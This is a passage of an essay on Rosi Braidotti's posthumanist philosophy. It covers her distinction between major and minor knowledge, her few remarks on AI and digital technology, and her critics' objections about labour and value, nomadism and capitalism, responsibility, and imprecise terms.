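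Braidotti's ethics favours "nonprofit experimentations with what we are capable of becoming". She adds the condition "nonprofit" because she thinks that when profit guides research, firms pursue the experiments that sell and neglect the rest. The condition does not come from Spinoza, and a company could in principle sell something that increases everyone's capacity to act.

### Major and minor knowledge in the digital humanities

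Braidotti takes her distinction between major and minor science from Deleuze and Guattari. They contrasted the state's official science, which works from fixed laws and plans, with the knowledge of people who work things out as they handle their material. One of their examples is the travelling masons who cut the stones of Gothic cathedrals on site, without an architect's full plan. In "Transversal Posthumanities", Braidotti uses "major" for knowledge that serves the present economy and "minor" for knowledge that communities, often marginal ones, produce for their own purposes.

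She applies the distinction to the digital humanities, the use of computers to study texts, images and history. On the major side, researchers have built digital archives and concordances, which are indexes of the words in a text. By 2019 the field had at least six specialized journals and an international network of centres. She says companies also use similar techniques on data about people's intimate lives, such as the billions of pages on Facebook. The minor side includes artists, activists and ordinary citizens, and she singles out citizen science and citizen journalism.

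The two sides can use the same tools. A program that finds patterns in a million documents will work on old newspapers, customers' messages or residents' complaints about a polluted river. The sides differ in who chooses the question and who can use the answer. This is why Braidotti thinks that a technology still has other possibilities after corporations invest in it.

In a parenthesis she concedes that the minority-driven groups include "a sizable right-wing political component". This matters because it means that being small, unofficial and independent of big business doesn't make a project good, so she needs her ethics to judge which projects are. She would presumably say that a forum that runs on hatred fails by that standard, since hatred diminishes people's capacity to relate to others, though its members might well reply that they feel more connected than ever.

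The major side can also pass the test, since a state-funded digital archive that anyone can search for free surely increases what people can do. Braidotti partly allows for this when she describes the relation between major and minor knowledge as a constant negotiation rather than a simple opposition. She says less about how far the minor side depends on the major. Citizen journalists publish on commercial platforms, and many scholars who defend minor knowledge draw a university salary. She does acknowledge that universities now leave many students in debt and rely on a large class of insecurely employed staff. She wants academics to share space and work without competing, but it is unclear who would pay for this.

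### What she has said about AI since 2024

Artificial intelligence comes up often in Braidotti's recent work, but usually as one item in a list of technologies. The *Interviews* page on her website includes an Italian press interview from 2 June 2024, with a headline about the optimism of algorithms and the quotation "Sarà la tecnologia a liberarci" ("It will be technology that frees us"). If the words are hers, they are surprising, because she had criticized Srnicek in *Posthuman Knowledge* for hoping that technology would free people from toil. But editors write headlines, and it is unclear from this one what technology is supposed to free us from.

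Braidotti's short Harvard book, *Posthuman Knowledge and the Critical Posthumanities*, is not much help either. The publisher's description mentions robots that care for people, landscapes of digital trash and the promise of synthetic biology. The lecture behind the book dates from 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the lecture could hardly have covered the chatbots that most people now mean by AI.

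She is more specific in *Radicalism, legacy, and the future of the Humanities*, Academia Europaea's January 2025 interview with her. She says AI almost epitomizes technological progress, then immediately mentions environmental damage and economic inequality. She praises the European Union for leading in the regulation of privacy and AI. She also wants scholars in the digital and environmental humanities to work together on the carbon footprint of computing, and to ask whether we need its most energy-intensive forms.

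Her figures, however, are for cryptocurrency, which she says uses as much electricity as Iceland or Argentina. Argentina uses several times as much as Iceland, so the comparison is loose, and it does not measure AI's consumption. The general point that digital technology consumes physical resources is sound, and Braidotti (2024) had already made it in the title of *Good Technology is Earthly*, a chapter for a book edited by the hosts of *The Good Robot*.

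In the Academia Europaea interview she names no AI company or model. Elsewhere she mostly names large platforms, such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, or rich men, such as Musk and Thiel. She has said little about generative AI, although her theory of how firms turn living beings into data would seem very relevant to systems trained on what people have written and drawn.

She has said even less about the danger that AI systems could escape human control, the subject of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). She comes closest in her 2021 discussion of *Novacene*, in which the scientist James Lovelock predicts that intelligent machines will take over from us. Braidotti repeats his hope that they will be kind, treats the story as partly science fiction, and complains that he leaves out the environment and the people such a future would exclude. The first complaint is unfair, because Lovelock expects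 the machines to preserve organic life to keep the planet cool. The second is typical of her, because she responds to the prospect of machines ruling over humans by asking which humans are meant.

Braidotti's main practical answer to the power of technology companies is still European regulation and redistribution. Her current biography lists *Post-Nationalism, the Unfinished Project of the European Union* as her latest monograph (Braidotti, 2026).

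## Where her critics disagree

Most of Braidotti's academic critics are on the left, as she is, and few defend Silicon Valley or the old ideal of "Man". They share her dislike of an economy that puts a price on every living thing, but they doubt that she has explained how it works or that her philosophy gives people much help in opposing it.

### Life, labour or machines

*The (European) Posthuman Predicament* (Terranova 2014), a largely admiring review of *The Posthuman*, contrasts Braidotti with Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who wrote *Empire* (2000). All three believe that life has a creative force which the powerful exploit but never fully control. Hardt and Negri find it in living labour, people's capacity to work, think and cooperate, while Braidotti finds it in zoe, which runs through both nature and culture. Terranova does not say who is right, but a Marxist can turn the difference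 into an objection.

No one can profit from a genetic code until someone has taken a sample, sequenced it and worked out what the sequence does. Scientists made the oncomouse, and technicians have to feed it. Marx held that nature produces useful things but that only labour adds the value from which profits come. On his theory, the owner of a patent collects something like rent, a share of the value that workers elsewhere have created. Terranova herself argued in 2000 that people who wrote and chatted online without pay were doing free labour for internet companies. If so, Facebook's data are the product of its users' work, and treating the data as a product of "life" hides the question of who should be paid.

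Braidotti replies that Negri and other Italian Marxists analyse subjectivity well but neglect science and technology. Sutherland (2014), otherwise a severe critic of hers, thinks in *Intensive mobilities* that she is almost certainly right about that. But a Marxist could learn a great deal of biology and still believe that profit comes from labour. Melinda Cooper's work on biotechnology offers Braidotti a better reply. A mouse that passes on a patented gene does part of the manufacturing without earning a wage. The Marxist would have to say that the mouse is only a tool, like a loom, even though, unlike a loom, it can reproduce.

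Part of this dispute is about what "value" means, which no company's accounts can settle, but the case of Myriad Genetics shows what can happen when a firm loses exclusive control of some information but keeps its staff and laboratories. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that Myriad could not patent two naturally occurring genes that affect the risk of breast cancer. Competitors soon offered their own tests, but Myriad still had a private database, built up over years of testing, of what patients' mutations meant. Braidotti would rightly see that database as capital. A Marxist would reply that it was valuable because competitors could not use it, which makes the income from it look like rent.

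Two events of late 2026 offer another rough test, though neither Braidotti nor these critics proposed it. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Companies that deal in information evidently need an enormous amount of physical infrastructure.

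The other event is the sale of Character.AI, a service whose users talk to artificial companions, often about intimate matters. Investors once valued it at over $1 billion. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale includes users' data, except data from people under 18. The low price seems to count against the claim that data banks are "the true capital today".

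Neither figure is conclusive, though together they seem to favour machines over data. The $3 trillion is a cost, and a company may spend heavily on buildings because it expects the information processed there to make money. The figure does not support the Marxist's case either, since on Marx's theory machines only pass on value they already contain. Braidotti could fit it into her 2019 account, in which the real capital is the self-organizing power of the new technologies, but a theory that can accommodate both data banks and data centers is hard to test.

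Character.AI was bankrupt and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of its users' chats, and the winning bid included no separate price for the data. Google had hired the company's founders in 2024, so some of what investors once valued had already left. If anything, this supports the view that the value came from labour. Sales of data alone, rather than as part of a failing company, would be much better evidence.

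### Nomads and yuppies

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek made a different charge in *Organs without Bodies* (2004), a book about Deleuze. According to Sandifer's (2004) summary of its last chapter, Žižek thinks that Deleuze's politics epitomize the present-day capitalism they are supposed to subvert. He imagines a yuppie who reads Deleuze and Guattari with delight because they seem to describe his job. They write about feelings that pass between people without any message, as in his advertisements, and about new intensities of experience, which he hopes to sell in a virtual sex game. Miah (2007), in a note on the book, picked out the serious underlying question of how anyone can revolutionize an order "whose very principle is self-revolutionizing".

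Žižek was partly criticizing Deleuze's followers. Electronic Book Review's *Putting the Brakes on the Žižek Machine* explains that he dismissed much of their work as "radical chic" and preferred a reading of Deleuze closer to Hegel and psychoanalysis. Sutherland, who quotes Žižek repeatedly, makes a similar charge against Braidotti.

Sutherland mainly criticizes Braidotti's image of the nomad, a person who has given up longing for a fixed identity. She first used it for feminist purposes, arguing that philosophers from Aristotle to Freud had described women as passive and immobile, so movement was new and exciting for women. Sutherland accepts that mobility can be liberating, but points out that employers now demand it. He says that people have to move, retrain and reinvent themselves, and that most refugees would be glad of something fixed. He adds that financiers were talking about "liquidity"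 and "cash flow" long before social theorists did.

Sutherland's best argument is about zoe, Braidotti's term for life, which she thinks always has more creative power than any system can capture. He asks why anyone would stop exploiting the planet after hearing that there is always a surplus in reserve, which is much the same assumption a company needs to plan for endless growth.

Braidotti anticipated the criticism that her mobile, nomadic subject imitates capitalism. In *Transpositions* she argued that a mobile world calls for a mobile subject, and that this is "no blind mimesis, as the cynics are likely to insinuate". She intended her nomadism to be strictly non-profit. Sutherland finds that assurance rather empty, and asks why a new idea of the person should look so much like the one the economy already imposes.

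A better reply is her long-standing claim that under capitalism goods circulate much more freely than people. In her interview with Heather Davis for Amodern, she calls the system's forms of mobility "perverse". Žižek also complains that words like "nomadic" cover both the globetrotting academic and the refugee, hiding a gap like the one between dieting and starving. Braidotti can answer this too, because she explicitly separates the refugee from the frequent flyer.

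Braidotti could answer the problem of endless surplus with her argument in *Transpositions* that a body can bear only so much intensity before it breaks down, but she would need to give that limit as much prominence as she gives the surplus.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2020), in a blog post titled *Against the theoretical avant-garde*, also complains of an "oddly neoliberal tinge" in *Posthuman Knowledge*. He finds it in her attitude to ideas. Braidotti takes the stream of new terms and academic fields as a sign of vitality, and he compares this to the modernizing politics of Tony Blair, who assumed that old concepts could not cope with new realities. Carrigan is offended, too, by a passage in which she says that cognitive capitalism will need "generalists, dreamers" and calls refugees a "resource" for education. "Resource" is an unfortunate word, but she is proposing that refugees should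 teach, which is hardly exploitation. His stronger complaint is that, without the Deleuzian vocabulary, much of her advice amounts to self-care, such as changing one's outlook and finding opportunities in suffering.

A resemblance between two vocabularies does not show that one serves the other. Knowing who uses Braidotti's ideas, and for what, would be more useful. In the interview *Borrowed Energy* (2018), she describes the nomadic as "a navigational tool, not a concept", and her interviewer mentions that it reportedly influenced the Russian protest group Pussy Riot. That influence would count in her favour, but it would count against her if a university quoted her while closing departments.

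Sutherland thinks capitalism's fluidity is largely a myth and that every flow depends on something fixed, such as a state that guards its borders. Thirty-year leases on data centers fit his view rather well. If he is right, a philosophy of movement resembles the actual economy less than Žižek feared, but Braidotti's "spinning machine" describes only part of that economy.

### Who answers for what

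Posthumanists tend to see human action as the work of larger arrangements of people, machines and other species. This view risks leaving nobody responsible for anything. Rehmann (2026), in *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*, traces the problem from Althusser, who reduced individuals to effects of social structures and their ideologies, through Foucault and Deleuze to the early work of Judith Butler and to Karen Barad, an American theorist who extends agency to matter itself. Rehmann argues that the people who act and intervene disappear in all of these theories, and that this excuses human beings from responsibility at a time when ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist transhumanism" threaten humanity and the biosphere.

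Rehmann makes this case without naming Braidotti in the abstract or introduction. The objection is to her tradition and applies only partly to her, because she has insisted for years on keeping the concept of the subject.

She made the point against Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who described action as the joint effect of networks of people and things. A speed bump slows drivers down as a police officer would, so Latour counts it as an actor too. In a 2006 article, Braidotti praised Donna Haraway because, "contrary to Bruno Latour", Haraway stresses the subject's importance for ethical and political accountability. Terranova reports that in *The Posthuman* Braidotti also objects to the claimed political neutrality of approaches like Latour's. These arguments are her reply to the charge that posthumanists abolish the person who acts, though she made them long before Rehmann wrote.

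In *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism*, two other critics, Carrigan and Porpora (2021), call her arguments for keeping the subject the most compelling feature of her account. As critical realists, they believe that social structures and people's capacity to reflect on their lives are real and have effects, whatever theorists say about them. They think she celebrates people's capacity to change without explaining the conditions under which they can use it.

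Carrigan and Porpora also object to what Braidotti says about blame. In *Posthuman Knowledge* she recommends "a kind of ontological pacifism", which means that people cannot blame their misfortunes on outside circumstances alone, such as a bush fire. She adds that apportioning blame is ineffectual and unjust. Carrigan and Porpora point out that politicians who dismiss poverty as an excuse for crime could say much the same.

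Carrigan and Porpora are equally wary of Braidotti's wish to extend legal personality beyond human beings. They see the appeal of extending it to nature, but imagine a company using the legal status of its robots to protect itself from lawsuits over mass redundancies. Corporations have long been legal persons, with results Braidotti is unlikely to welcome. She hopes that a similar status for data could free data from the market. Carrigan and Porpora reply that it might instead weaken people's claims to data about themselves.

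Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, argues that moral agency depends on distinctively human faculties, and that a theory which plays these down may end up assigning the same agency to everything. For example, if a flood destroys a village, the people who built the dam badly can be asked to explain themselves, but the flood cannot. *On Progress and Reason*, an article on transhumanism, argues that transhumanists can exploit the blurring of boundaries. It compares Braidotti's statement that humans yearn to disappear into a "generative flow of becoming" to the dream of a digital hive mind. The comparison is unfair because Braidotti is writing about how to accept death, which people who want to upload their minds hope to avoid.

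Susen cites Braidotti's view that the "burden of responsibility" for the state of the environment falls on our species. This is hard to reconcile with her view that apportioning blame is unjust. She could reply that blame and accountability are different, since a court can order a company to clean up a river without deciding that anyone was wicked. That seems a good reply, but a whole species is too large a group to hold accountable. It includes both subsistence farmers and the heads of oil companies, and she would have to say which of them are responsible.

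Court cases provide some evidence about what happens when non-humans acquire rights. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature in the country's constitution to stop mining in the Los Cedros forest. Recognizing the forest's rights made companies more answerable. But people had to argue the forest's case, and if a robot had rights, its manufacturer's lawyers would presumably argue for it. The effect on responsibility depends heavily on who is allowed to speak for the non-human.

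### Precision and evidence

Susen's longest complaint is about Braidotti's terms. He finds her "we" vague because it is unclear whether it includes all living beings. He also finds it presumptuous because he thinks it is far-fetched to claim that everyone is becoming posthumanist. In his view, how posthumanist someone has become depends on things like class, gender and age. He thinks that if "subject" covers animals, seeds and machines as well as people, it refers to "everything and nothing".

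Terranova's review suggests a more sympathetic reading of "we". She was struck by how much of *The Posthuman* is about Europe, and thinks Braidotti speaks particularly to Europe's universities in crisis and its insecurely employed intellectuals. This reading would make "we" more precise, but the word would then refer to a much smaller group than the whole planet.

Some of Susen's other points are weaker. He calls "relational ethics" a pleonasm because all ethics is about relations. But Braidotti's phrase distinguishes an ethics that begins with the relations that made people who they are from one that begins with independent individuals and asks what they owe each other. Susen is more convincing when he says that she attacks positions hardly anyone holds, such as the belief that scholarly disciplines should stay pure. He also notices that she opposes binary thinking but divides science into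 "major" and "minor" kinds and plainly disapproves of one.

More generally, Susen thinks Braidotti wants to have it both ways, as both a humanist and an anti-humanist, and as a critic of capitalism who is willing to work with corporations. Braidotti had already given an answer of sorts in the interview *A Missing People*, where she says that the present economy works by "and-and" rather than either/or, so resistance to it cannot follow a single line. This reasonably describes a university department that criticizes corporations and takes their money. But it does not justify making two statements that contradict each other, because a contradictory world can still be described consistently.

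Braidotti defends her style in *The Posthuman*, where she praises her teachers for risking ridicule with language that shocks people out of their habits. That may justify a deliberately provocative image like the nomad, but it doesn't justify a factual claim, such as her statement that data banks are the true capital today. Carrigan and Porpora say she mixes the two when she writes of the "conceptual structure of matter itself", since concepts belong to our understanding of matter rather than to matter. They think such slips make it hard to tell whether the world has changed or only the way theorists talk about it.

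Some critics class Braidotti's work as what the British sociologist Mike Savage calls epochal theorizing, which announces a new age and offers an overview that nobody intends to test. They acknowledge that she often describes her work as empirically grounded, but say that her examples are brief and that she soon returns to more abstract matters. This is a little harsh on *The Posthuman*, at least, which discusses patents, drones and farm subsidies. But she mostly uses these cases to illustrate conclusions she has already reached, and seldom looks for a case that might count against them.

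Braidotti writes that modern science has "reinforced and updated" Spinoza's belief in the unity of matter. Terranova calls this one of the book's most audacious and "deceptively easy" leaps. She asks whether it keeps philosophy subordinate to science, since Spinoza now seems to need biologists to confirm him. The question is awkward for Braidotti because she wants the humanities to stop deferring to the natural sciences.

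The argument from biology also has a logical problem, because someone who thinks the world contains many separate substances can accept every result showing that cells organize themselves. Braidotti could reply that "reinforced" is weaker than "proved", and that she claims only a good fit between Spinoza and the science. No experiment could decide the larger claim that all matter is one.

Carrigan and Porpora admit that posthumanist ideas can be useful in research. Their example is the Australian sociologist Deborah Lupton, who studies people who track their own sleep, steps or moods with digital devices. She treats person, device and data as one "more-than-human" assemblage, and this led her to look closely at how the body and its sensors work together. She found that people often take up self-tracking at a turning point, such as a milestone birthday, the birth of a child or the diagnosis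 of a serious illness. Carrigan and Porpora think one could describe all this as ordinary human reflection, but concede that this description would not have helped anyone do the research.

Researchers could study Braidotti's economic claims in a similar way, for instance by finding out how often insurers set prices based on people's genes and how much they earn from it. In the United States the answers should vary by type of policy, because a 2008 federal law bans health insurers from doing this but does not cover life insurance.
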